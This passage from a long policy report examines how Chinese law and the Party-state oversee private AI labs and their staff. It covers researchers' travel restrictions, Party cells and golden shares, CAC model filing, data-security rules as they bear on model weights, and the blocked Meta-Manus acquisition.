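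The restrictions continue after a researcher leaves a post that involves secrets. She hands back secret material, loses access to classified systems and signs another pledge. During a restricted period that follows, she may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. Her employer decides how long this period lasts, as neither the law nor the implementing regulations set a length. Her duty to keep the secrets continues after the period ends. The law provides for benefits or compensation for people whose rights suffer because of secrecy.

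### An engineer invited to a conference

A hypothetical engineer trains language models at a private lab in Hangzhou. She does not hold a state-secrets post and has never worked on a government contract. A machine-learning conference in Singapore has accepted her paper, and she wants to present it there.

The researcher should be able to get a passport easily because she works for a private company. Song explains that some public servants and employees of state-owned companies need a statement from their employer when they apply. The 2026 provisions require her to give her true reason for travelling. Immigration officers can ask for documents and electronic data to check it, and whoever wrote her invitation is responsible for its accuracy. Officers could stop her if she falsely claimed to be going on holiday, but if she is attending a real conference and says so, she faces some paperwork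 at most.

The State Secrets Law doesn't apply to the researcher. She would know if it did, because her employer would have vetted her and had her sign a secrecy pledge.

The export ground in Article 4 doesn't apply to her yet, because accepting an invitation isn't a breach, though what she says in Singapore could be. Song and Guan say that oral communication, remote access and carrying portable devices could all count as sending controlled technology abroad. They list AI research staff among the people who need particular care, and advise key technical staff to check beforehand whether their material is controlled and to keep a record of the check. If she reveals a controlled technique, MOFCOM can stop her next trip, but the audience will already have heard it, so Article 4 works mainly by deterrence.

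The 2013 national-security ground for exit bans can apply to a researcher who hasn't been accused of anything. A State Council department can stop her from leaving if it decides that her trip may harm national interests. Her managers and city officials can't make that decision.

A researcher's lab may require staff to get permission to travel. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer's internal approval and custody of travel documents from a formal exit ban, which only a competent authority can impose and border officers enforce. The same distinction should hold for a private employer. If she travels without the lab's permission, she may lose her job, but border officers have no reason to stop her unless an authority has sent them her name.

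High-Flyer reportedly kept the passports of some DeepSeek staff. The Passport Law lets courts, prosecutors, police, state-security bodies and administrative supervisors seize the passports of people involved in a pending case, but it gives employers no such power. A private lab that holds passports therefore has to rely on its employees' consent, or on their reluctance to object.

None of these published rules requires the engineer to ask the "relevant authorities" for permission before she flies, but Bloomberg reports that people much like her must. An unpublished rule may exist, but it seems more likely that the approval requirement depends on the national-security ground without formally using it. An official can tell her to apply for permission without citing a rule, because everyone involved knows that a department in Beijing could ban her if she refused. This is also much less work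 for the state, which can instruct the engineers' employers with a few phone calls. Formally banning several hundred engineers would take several hundred decisions, each requiring notice or a reason to withhold it.

Chinese authorities have restricted travel without a legal basis before, so the lack of one here is not a good reason to doubt Bloomberg's reports. Song describes two examples. In 2015, police in Ili, a prefecture in Xinjiang, ordered all residents with ordinary passports to hand them in. In 2021, the immigration authorities stopped issuing new passports for non-essential travel because of the pandemic. She finds no basis in the Passport Law for either measure.

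### What she can do if someone stops her

The engineer can challenge a formal exit ban through the ordinary remedies of Chinese administrative law. She can ask for reconsideration, normally by the same State Council department that imposed the ban, and she can sue. Song and Guan interpret the duty of notice to mean that she must be told of the ban before it takes effect. Article 6 sets no such deadline, and under it immigration officers also inform people when they enforce a ban, so she might find out at the airport.

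A Shanghai case shows how hard such a lawsuit could be. The city's exit-entry bureau refused Zhao Qinjun a new passport because the police had put him on an internal list as a fraud suspect. According to Song, Zhao said that nobody had charged him or told him he was a suspect. The court dismissed his appeal. It found that the bureau had followed the Passport Law, and held that a different proceeding would have to decide whether the police had been right to list him. The engineer would face the same problem, because border officers only carry out another authority's decision. She would have to sue that authority to challenge the ban itself, and she may not know which one it is if it has withheld notice on security grounds.

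If an official or a manager merely tells a researcher not to go, there is no exit ban and Article 6 doesn't apply. She has no written decision to show a court. She can ask for her passport back or complain about her employer, but either would probably damage her career. In this respect, a colleague whose post involves state secrets is better off. He knows that he is restricted and which procedure applies, and he can claim compensation.

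## How do Party and state oversee private AI labs?

The Party and the state have several ways to influence a private AI lab besides keeping its staff in the country. Officials designed most of them to control what the public reads and watches, or to keep companies politically loyal. Of those in the table, only the police system for grading network security is mainly meant to keep intruders out.

| Means of influence | Main purpose | Protection for model weights |
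| --- | --- | --- |
| Party organizations inside companies | Political loyalty | None in law, though members could report on colleagues |
| Special management shares | Control of news and video | None; a state director sees business plans |
| CAC filing and security assessment | Content of public AI services | Very little; unreleased models fall outside it |
| Summonses and visits | Enforcing whatever rule is at issue | Indirect, and usually after a suspected leak |
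| Unwritten instructions | Travel, investors, foreign contacts | Possibly some for know-how |
| National Intelligence Law | Help for the intelligence services | None; it gives the state a way in |
| Police grading of network security | Defence against intrusion | Some, as for any company's data |

### Party organizations

Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), last revised that December, requires companies, including private ones, to have a Communist Party organization in line with the Party's constitution and to give it the "necessary conditions" for its activities. The Party constitution calls for an organization wherever at least three full members work, a threshold that any lab with a hundred Chinese graduates almost certainly meets.

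Article 18 does not give this organization a board seat, a vote or the right to see the company's code. In state-funded companies, the same law gives it a leading role and a part in discussing major business decisions. Its influence in a private lab therefore depends on who belongs to it. Party instructions go straight to the lab's decision-makers if a founder or senior manager runs the organization, but it may do little more than hold study sessions if a few junior engineers run it.

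After regulators shut ByteDance's joke-sharing app over vulgar content in April 2018, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized and promised to strengthen Party-building in the company. This happened years before ByteDance had a competitive AI model.

Outsiders know almost nothing about what Party organizations do at AI labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Party members there could in principle warn officials about a colleague who plans to emigrate, but Article 18 does not require them to vet staff or guard servers.

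### Special management shares

A special management share, which foreign writers mostly call a golden share, is a small state holding in a private company. It is usually 1% but gives the state far more rights than a stake that size normally would. According to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a Financial Times story, the state has commonly used these shares since 2015 to influence private news and content companies. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to demand a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

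ByteDance is the best-documented case. In April 2021 three state bodies, including a fund connected to the CAC, paid 2 million yuan (about €275,000) for 1% of its main Chinese unit. This let them nominate one of the unit's three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the CAC's supervision of online commentary. The company's charter gives Wu a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the division of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters. But the unit can't appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, in effect the group's chief censor, without his approval, and he may chair the content safety committee or pick its chair.

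ByteDance said that the unit holds the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao, and has no say in the group's global operations. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the state had no stake in the Cayman Islands parent company (Yang and Goh, 2021). In January 2023, a CAC-backed fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. Two people involved said the aim was tighter control over content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. Tencent was still negotiating at that point.

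Observers explained the ByteDance stake in different ways. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang and Goh that the government feared private firms were gaining too much data and power. He said further stakes could turn many of them into a light version of state enterprises. Oster and Osawa, writing for The Information, saw the stake as part of an effort to supervise all social media and news. The charter fits Oster and Osawa's explanation better, because the powers Wu can use without the other directors concern content.

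A state director can learn much about a company's plans, but Wu's reported rights don't include vetting staff, inspecting servers or ordering a security audit. The units involved run content platforms, and ByteDance's Doubao did not yet exist when Wu joined the board. The documented cases don't include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The CAC's investment fund has also put money into the AI companies SenseTime and CloudWalk, but Yang and Goh mention no special rights in either company.

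### Filing a model with the CAC

A lab must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The requirements are in the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarizes Article 17 as requiring providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people to register the model and pass a security assessment before release. Providers must also use lawful training data and keep content consistent with "core socialist values", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and here it refers largely to what a model might write.

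*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the filing procedure. Companies file ordinary recommendation algorithms entirely online. For a large language model, they also deal in person with the local CAC office, which holds repeated consultations and tests, although no law explicitly provides for this stage. In practice, the model must meet a national standard from 2025. An app that only calls a model already on file needs only a simpler registration with the local office. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the full filing and 481 apps had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

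Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of which agencies govern AI in Washington and Beijing, treats "filing" as China's main clearance procedure for generative AI. Despite the name, filing works much like licensing, since a lab can't lawfully launch its chatbot in China until it has passed.

Filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does little to protect model weights. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the measures cover public services but not internal research and use. A lab can therefore train a model and use it in-house for months before it has to file, which is when the weights are worth most to a thief. Filing may also add a small security risk, because the lab has to show officials how it built and tested its model.

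*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues more hopefully that assessment before release and monitoring afterwards could be extended to more severe threats. The CAC would then have to test for quite different things. A comprehensive AI law might require such tests, but the legislature hasn't passed one, although it has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023.

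The police come closer to protecting weights. The Ministry of Public Security regulates companies' network security under the graded protection system, and Asia Society finds that the ministry is increasingly concerned with vulnerabilities in AI. The system is part of China's general data-security rules, not a programme for AI labs. Asia Society also concludes that Beijing has no agency with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Chinese testers appear to work less closely with labs than the American testing centre CAISI does. There is no public sign that a state agency regularly inspects how DeepSeek or Alibaba stores its weights.

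### Summonses and unwritten instructions

When the CAC suspects a problem, it can summon a company without going to court, and it can order a product withdrawn (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). In September 2026 it reportedly called in seven Chinese labs that Anthropic had accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot about user data that may have reached Anthropic. The Information first reported this, and neither company had commented publicly. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest known case of officials questioning staff at named AI labs, though they started only after the data might already have left.

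Officials also visit companies. While at the CAC, Wu Shugang toured firms around the country to lead study sessions on the Party and Xi Jinping. The local offices' model tests are more technical, but they mostly serve the same content rules.

Other instructions have no published text. The main examples are the reported travel restrictions and Zhejiang's screening of DeepSeek's investors. Labs have reason to comply because their next product will need clearance, which officials can speed up or delay. Unwritten instructions also suit officials because they are easy to change or deny.

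Such unwritten instructions may well protect know-how by limiting whom researchers meet, but they are a poor basis for a security programme. A lab's security staff have no text to check their practice against, and two labs may have heard different versions of the same order.

### The duty to help the intelligence services

Foreign critics of Chinese technology companies often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for this help. Article 16 allows their officers, with approval, to enter restricted premises, question people and read files.

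Officers could presumably use these articles to ask a lab for user conversations, an engineer's time or a copy of an unreleased model. The scope of the duty is disputed. Defenders of the law stress that it covers only lawful intelligence work and that Article 8 protects the rights of individuals and organizations, but a company that must keep a request secret has no realistic way to contest it in court. No request to a named AI lab is publicly known, though outsiders probably wouldn't hear of one because of the duty of secrecy.

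The law does not protect a lab from foreign spies. It may slightly increase the risk of theft, because spies could also steal any copy of the weights stored on an intelligence agency's servers.

### The meetings that did not take place

In July 2026, some of China's leading technology companies declined to meet a delegation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice chair, said their absence "is itself a data point". The trip was the commission's first to China since 2019. *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), the commission's own statement, reports that the delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and industry representatives in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, but that many other meetings it wanted fell through.

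He didn't say what it showed, but analysts took it as a sign of Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy, according to Razdan's South China Morning Post story, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (2026). The Shanghai news site Guancha summarized that story in *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026), which quotes Denis Simon, a long-time analyst of Chinese technology. Simon said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder, and sees risk and little strategic gain in allowing executives to speak candidly to it.

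Simon's explanation assumes that the executives needed permission, but David Zhang of the consultancy Trivium China offered an explanation that doesn't depend on that. He argued that anything a company said could appear in the commission's annual report and become a reason for the next round of restrictions. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a short item on a Chinese state news site, hints at the same motive by recalling that the commission called in 2025 for tighter export controls and more sanctions. The timing was also bad, because the delegation arrived while Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models.

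None of these accounts reports a state order. Chinese officials received the delegation, so Beijing was not boycotting it. The government may have preferred to do the talking itself. But a company that speaks carelessly to the commission risks American sanctions, while a ministry doesn't, and that alone could explain why the companies turned the delegation away and the officials didn't. The episode is weak evidence that the state controls the labs' foreign contacts. It would be stronger evidence if the same companies had also turned away foreign visitors who had no influence over sanctions.

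### How centralized is the system?

Scholars of Chinese politics disagree about how much the leadership directs and how much it has to bargain. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue in *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021) that the Party has come to put its political security ahead of economic growth, and that the line between state and private business has blurred. On their reading, Party organizations in companies and 1% state stakes are parts of one overall policy, and the travel controls on private researchers would fit it well.

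Zhuang Rongwen runs the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), directs the office of the Party commission above it and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over that commission, so Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the leadership quickly. The state's financial influence has also grown. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

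Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out the bargaining view in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects. They found that ministries and provinces divided authority among themselves and had to negotiate to get anything done. Asia Society describes a similar division in AI policy. The CAC focuses on online content and data, the industry ministry on standards and growth, the NDRC on planning and computing infrastructure, and the security ministries on crime and spies. Asia Society calls the arrangement "fragmented by design" because Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders and given none of them responsibility for all of AI. The NDRC may step into a sensitive case that MOFCOM is already handling. Companies resist too. The National Data Administration reportedly met opposition when it tried to inventory corporate data.

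Local governments have their own interests in how AI companies are overseen. Tencent wanted a state entity from Shenzhen, its home city, to take its special management share instead of the Beijing-based fund, and executives at the streaming service Bilibili hoped for one from Shanghai. Beijing advertises its lead in AI, and Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counts 201 registered models there, 109 of them fine-tuned from other registered models. A city competing for AI companies presumably doesn't want its own CAC office to be the strictest in the country.

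Tencent's case gives some support to both views. The company could bargain over which official body would hold the share. But a person briefed on the talks told the Financial Times that "the state is not going away," and there is no sign that Tencent could refuse to give up a share.

The labs also remain private competitors. When DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in June 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, according to South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. There had been speculation that a national chip fund would lead the round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that state-backed institutions joined a further round of nearly US$16 billion in October. Moonshot, Z.ai and the start-up MiniMax each have their own investors and valuations.

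The Chinese state is most coordinated where the leadership has a settled aim. Agencies can then act fast, as they did over political content and the sale of Manus, and a lab can hardly refuse. Agencies and cities bargain over most other questions, which seem to include how to protect model weights. The system is therefore only partly centralized. The CAC clears AI services offered to the public, unnamed agencies approve trips abroad, and private founders still provide much of the money. As far as outsiders can tell, each lab decides which employees can copy its weights.

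## What does data-security law require of an AI developer?

Chinese law requires every AI developer to protect the data on its systems against theft, and adds stricter duties if officials class any of it as important. None of the three main texts mentions model weights. A lab must therefore protect its weights under the same general rules as ordinary business data, unless a government department has decided that they matter to national security.

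### The three texts

The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016 and mainly concerns networks. Its first amendment took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised fines, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The amendment also added an article on AI, which the research centre CSET translates in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The article provides for state support for algorithms, training data and computing power, and for closer monitoring of risks, but gives developers no specific duty.

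The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021. It covers any record of information "in electronic or other form", including paper notebooks (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, add detail for electronic data that companies handle over networks (unofficial English version by Sabio, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*). Of the two, only the Regulations place a duty specifically on providers of generative AI.

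### Classes of data

The Data Security Law grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered or stole it. The Regulations add a threshold for companies that hold personal information on a very large number of people.

| Class | Who decides | Main duties | Sending it abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General data | Nobody; this is the default | Security procedures, staff training, technical protection, incident reports | No data-security assessment, unless it is personal information |
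| Personal information on more than 10 million people | The number of people settles it | Also a head of data security, a security department, and a plan for the data if the company merges or closes | A CAC assessment, certification, a standard contract or another listed ground |
| Important data | Ministries and local governments, through catalogues | Also a yearly risk assessment, and another before sharing the data | Only after a CAC security assessment |
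| Core data | The law describes it broadly and names no single decision-maker | Stricter rules, which the state sets separately | Separate state rules |

Important data is data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Companies must identify and declare data that might qualify. According to the law firm JunHe's summary of answers the CAC published in May 2025, ministries and local governments draw up the lists of important data for their own fields and regions, then either notify the company or publish their decision. Because the notice can be private, outsiders can't rule out that some lab's weights are already on a list.

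It isn't obvious which ministry would put them there. The transport ministry's data-security rules of June 2026 follow the principle that whoever manages a line of business is also responsible for its data security. This works for railways and ports, but a language model can be used in any line of business. Finance has gone further than most fields. In June 2026 six agencies published a guide for financial information services that includes numerical tests for when personal information may become important data, according to a Han Kun analysis.

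A company with important data must appoint a head of data security from its management team, who may report directly to the regulator. For certain types and amounts of important data, the company must also check the backgrounds of this person and of staff in key posts, and may ask the police or state security for help. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecoms and energy networks, have a similar duty. These checks are the closest these laws come to the intensive vetting that Aschenbrenner wanted the state to do, and they apply to a lab only if officials classify its data as important or its systems as critical infrastructure.

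The rules on yearly risk assessments took effect on 20 August 2026 and give companies 20 working days to send each report to their regulator. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* (2026) lists AI risks that the assessment must cover, including poisoned training data and models that memorize and reveal personal information. Companies without important data do not have to carry out these assessments, although the rules encourage them to assess themselves every three years.

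### Grades for computer systems

The Multi-Level Protection Scheme, run by the police, grades computer systems rather than data, based on the harm a successful attack would do. An attack on a grade 1 system would harm people or organizations but not the public. At grade 2, it would severely harm people or organizations, or threaten social order. At grade 3, it would severely threaten social order, or threaten national security. Grades 4 and 5 cover still greater threats to the public and the state.

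This scale fits AI labs poorly. If a thief copies a lab's best model and the lab loses its lead, the loss is commercial, and even an exceptionally severe loss to an organization is rated only grade 2. A system that stores the model's weights would reach grade 3 only if officials or the lab thought the theft would hurt the country or the public.

At every grade, the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to put someone in charge of security, defend against intrusion, use measures such as encryption, and keep network logs for at least six months. At grade 2 and above, an audit firm licensed by a body connected to the police ministry must also examine the system, according to the compliance service DataGuidance. Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)* lists ten areas that grade 3 covers, from the physical site to personnel and daily operations.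 The company files its grade with the authorities and undergoes periodic testing.

Alibaba Cloud's *Appendix 2* gives the company's customers more practical advice. They should divide their network into zones and control traffic in and out of it by individual port, the numbered channel through which a program connects. They should also block and record intrusions at the network's border and audit the logs of what users do.

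Such controls would make it harder for an outsider to copy a very large file of weights unnoticed. They would do less to stop an engineer who has permission to move the file. The logs might identify the engineer afterwards, but a company that keeps them only for the minimum six months could have none left to examine if it discovers the theft after that. Most of these controls are ordinary good practice in a large company, and they fall well short of the isolated data centres that Aschenbrenner proposed.

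### What the law covers at one lab

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou runs a popular chatbot and is testing a stronger model that it hasn't released. The lab holds the weights of both models, a training set, its users' conversations and its researchers' notes.

The law applies most clearly to user conversations. Conversations that can identify users are personal information, so the lab must keep them confidential and may not pass them on without consent. If they leak, it must tell the users and the authorities. Once the lab holds information on more than 10 million people, it also needs a head of data security and a security department. It can send conversations abroad only on one of the grounds in the Regulations. In September 2026, the CAC reportedly questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot about user data, the asset on which officials' legal position is strongest.

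Training data is the only asset of AI developers that the law names specifically. Article 19 of the Regulations requires providers of generative AI to strengthen their security management of training data and to take effective measures against risks, but it does not specify those measures. A provider that refuses to correct a failing can be fined up to 1 million yuan. Parts of the training data could also count as important data if they came from, for example, a hospital or a railway operator. But much of a language model's training data is public text, which makes it the asset that a competitor could most easily collect for itself.

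The researchers' notes are also data, even on paper, so the basic duties apply to them. Stricter duties would apply only if a ministry listed their contents as important data or if officials classified them as state secrets, which would bring them under the State Secrets Law. Otherwise, the lab depends mostly on trade-secret law, which lets it pursue someone who takes valuable information it has kept confidential. China issued new trade-secret rules in 2026, which China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) describes as a modernization of enforcement rather than a major legal reform. The three data texts cover only records, so they don't apply to what a researcher remembers.

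A file of weights is clearly an electronic record, so the lab must protect it with measures such as encryption and access control. It may also be "important data," but this is uncertain. There is a good argument for including an unreleased model that is very capable at cyberattacks, since its theft might directly endanger national security. The argument is much weaker for a model that is only slightly better than its rivals at writing advertising copy.

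Chinese regulators presumably don't treat the weights of openly released models as important data. Important data may go abroad only after a CAC assessment, and then only for the approved purpose and within the approved scope. Open-weight releases hardly fit these conditions, yet Moonshot and others keep making them. This inference doesn't extend to models that labs keep to themselves. But a lab that has declared the weights of such a model as possibly important can send them abroad without an assessment until a department confirms the classification, although technology-export rules might still stop it.

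Rules ranking below the three texts might mention model weights. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), a national standards committee opened a consultation in July 2026 on a draft standard for grading the security of AI applications, but the draft's title refers to applications, not to the models behind them. The risk-assessment rules, as Geopolitechs describes them, address leaks of personal data from models but barely address theft of the models themselves. Official protection specifically for weights could still exist in a technical standard or an unpublished catalogue.

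### Penalties and enforcement

A company that neglects its basic duties under the Data Security Law risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million yuan after a large leak. The maximum is 10 million yuan for serious cases of illegally sending important data abroad and for violations of the core-data rules that endanger the state. Those core-data violations can also lead to prosecution. Responsible managers pay separate fines. The amended Cybersecurity Law has a similar scale of fines, also up to 10 million yuan. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2025), regulators can now fine a company for a basic failing without waiting for it to cause harm or refuse to correct the problem.

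A fine of ten million yuan is about US$1.5 million, or 0.02% of what DeepSeek raised in June 2026. A well-funded lab could easily pay that. It would have more reason to fear losing its licence or having to suspend its service, both of which the Data Security Law allows after serious violations.

Some evidence shows that officials check compliance. Cybersecurity and data security were on the CAC's first list of inspection items for companies, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025). In a procurement notice, Shanghai's cyberspace office sought a contractor to inspect about 30 organizations by 15 October 2026, with a team of at least 15 local engineers. The work included checking how the organizations protected personal information and important data. The notice doesn't name them, so it's unclear whether any develop AI. Thirty is a small number for a city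 of Shanghai's size, though the police and sector regulators also run their own inspections.

There is also reason to doubt that companies comply fully. NSFOCUS's *网络安全 2026* (2026) reports that in March and April 2025 the police ministry sent letters telling organizations to update their filings under the protection scheme, inventory their data and fix known risks. NSFOCUS is a security company that earns money when others must comply. The ministry probably would not have needed to send the letters if most filings had been up to date. DataGuidance warns companies to check that their auditor is still licensed, because some firms have lost their licences. This suggests that auditors are supervised, but also that some of their approvals were unreliable. Bird & Bird noted that in May 2025 the State Council planned to draft full regulations for the scheme.

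The known punishments are mostly for collecting too much user data rather than failing to prevent its theft. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported in January 2026 that a Beijing company's app had uploaded records of which other apps people installed and deleted, even when they weren't using it. The app also demanded unnecessary access to storage when users uploaded AI avatars. The authorities warned the company and fined it an unspecified amount. A district office in Chongqing punished another company for illegally collecting facial data. In the best-known case, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan in July 2022 for violating the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the law on personal information, largely because it had collected too much data.

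These cases show that the CAC can hurt a large technology company when it wants to, but they are poor evidence that weights have become harder to steal. Showing that would require comparing break-ins before and after the laws, or testing defences both at labs that comply and at labs that don't. Any security benefit from the laws is probably largest at young companies. Alibaba sells the required controls to other businesses and would presumably use them without a law, but a start-up with 150 employees and no security department might not.

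### What officials learn about a lab

The same laws also let the state inspect companies' systems. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework* (2024) interprets the Regulations as a basis for broad supervision in China and abroad. Inspectors may question staff, copy documents about data security, and examine equipment and how security measures work. According to USITO's *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026), police rules that took effect on 1 October 2026 also allow remote inspections and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) notes that these rules cover data processing and algorithms more explicitly than the 2018 rules they replaced.

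The texts limit this access. Inspectors may not collect business information unrelated to data security or use what they learn for other purposes, and a company's yearly risk report leaves out the contents of its data. The police ministry's earlier draft required notice of the time and scope of any penetration test and forbade testers from disrupting the system. An inspector would therefore have trouble justifying copying a lab's weights. But the Data Security Law separately obliges companies to give the police and state security data that these agencies need to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must first go through "strict approval procedures", but a company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan.

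Supporters of the new assessment rules argue that assessments help a company match its defences to its real risks. Geopolitechs found that the final rules are easier on business than the draft. Companies may assess themselves, regulators have more discretion over whether to require an outside assessor, and assessors no longer have to report major risks to the state. This doesn't look like an attempt to collect as many secrets as possible. However, a lab with important data can largely assess itself, so the assessment gives limited assurance that the lab is secure.

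The paperwork is the more immediate danger to a lab. A risk report describes the lab's protective measures, known weaknesses and past incidents. It goes to a provincial or higher regulator, who must pass it on to the CAC's local office and the police. In Shanghai, the contractor had to keep its original inspection records and scan reports. A foreign intelligence service that broke into that contractor could learn the weak points of about 30 organizations, which would be more useful than attacking any of them without that information. Inspection still improves security if the organizations fix what the scans found before anyone steals the results.

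The clearest advantage of central control over leaving each lab to itself is quick reporting of break-ins. Since November 2025, companies have generally had to report a security incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*. If Moonshot noticed a spy in its systems one morning, the CAC could warn DeepSeek that afternoon. But DLA Piper (2025) describes a reportable incident as one that harms networks, systems or data and has negative effects on the nation, society or the economy. A thief who copies one company's weights leaves its systems running and its data intact, so the company could argue that it has nothing to report.

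## How does China control the sale, funding and release of AI?

China's strongest control over the sale of AI is its power to block or undo a foreign takeover. The government also requires licences for some technology exports and reviews Chinese investment abroad, and officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the best models. But in late 2026, Chinese labs were still publishing powerful models for anyone to download. The best-documented case of state control is Manus, a start-up that Meta bought and then had to give up. The case was difficult for Beijing because Manus had already moved to Singapore.

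### From Wuhan to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as research and web browsing with little supervision. The serial entrepreneur Xiao Hong founded its parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022. Chinese engineers built Manus in Wuhan and Beijing, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026). It was an immediate success in March 2025. By April, the American venture-capital firm Benchmark had led a US$75 million investment that valued the company at nearly US$500 million.

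Manus had American funding, and its investors feared scrutiny under US rules that have restricted American investment in some Chinese AI systems since January 2025. The founders also hoped to sell the company for billions of dollars. In June 2025 they moved its headquarters to Singapore, cut most of the Chinese team and closed the service in China (杨, 2026, *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*). Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) describes the company as taking its team and intellectual property with it, so presumably the core engineers moved and the others lost their jobs.

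Meta acquired Manus on 29 December 2025 for about US$2 billion. By then, Manus had annual recurring revenue of US$100 million, growing by 20% a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Meta began adding Manus's technology to its chatbots and to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### The review and the order to unwind

On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong said the ministry and other departments would look into the purchase, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the NDRC reportedly summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials asked the two Singapore-based men about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which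 cited three people with knowledge of the matter, so the ban is well sourced but not officially confirmed. Neither man faced charges or a formal investigation, according to National Technology News' *China bars founders of AI agent Manus from leaving country*, which also relies on the Financial Times.

The NDRC published its decision on 27 April. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) describes it as a one-sentence notice issued under a review mechanism that Beijing had never publicly used before. The lawyer Kenneth Zhou explains the mechanism in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). A foreign investor must file before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. An investor with less than half the shares can still count as having control if it can strongly influence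 decisions on staff, money or technology. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. They can clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If they prohibit a deal that has already closed, they can order the parties to sell the shares and restore the situation before the deal.

The mechanism covers foreign investment in China, but Manus was headquartered in Singapore, and the notice didn't explain why the mechanism applied. Zhou argues that Chinese regulators look at where a company's technology, founders and data came from, and that moving the holding company changes none of these. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) summarizes the principle as "origin over domicile". But the Financial Times reports that officials questioned the founders about Manus's entities inside China, which suggests a narrower basis. If the Singapore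 company still owned those entities, Meta's purchase was also an indirect investment in China, which the mechanism covers.

Under the narrow reading, other founders who want to sell their start-ups abroad might escape the review by closing every Chinese entity before the sale. Under the broad reading, they could not escape it once their engineers had built the product in China.

News accounts also differ on which law the deal broke. Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that the authorities cited unspecified laws on outbound investment. The NDRC's own statement, as reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), is the better evidence, and it refers to the review of inbound foreign investment.

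### What Beijing could reverse

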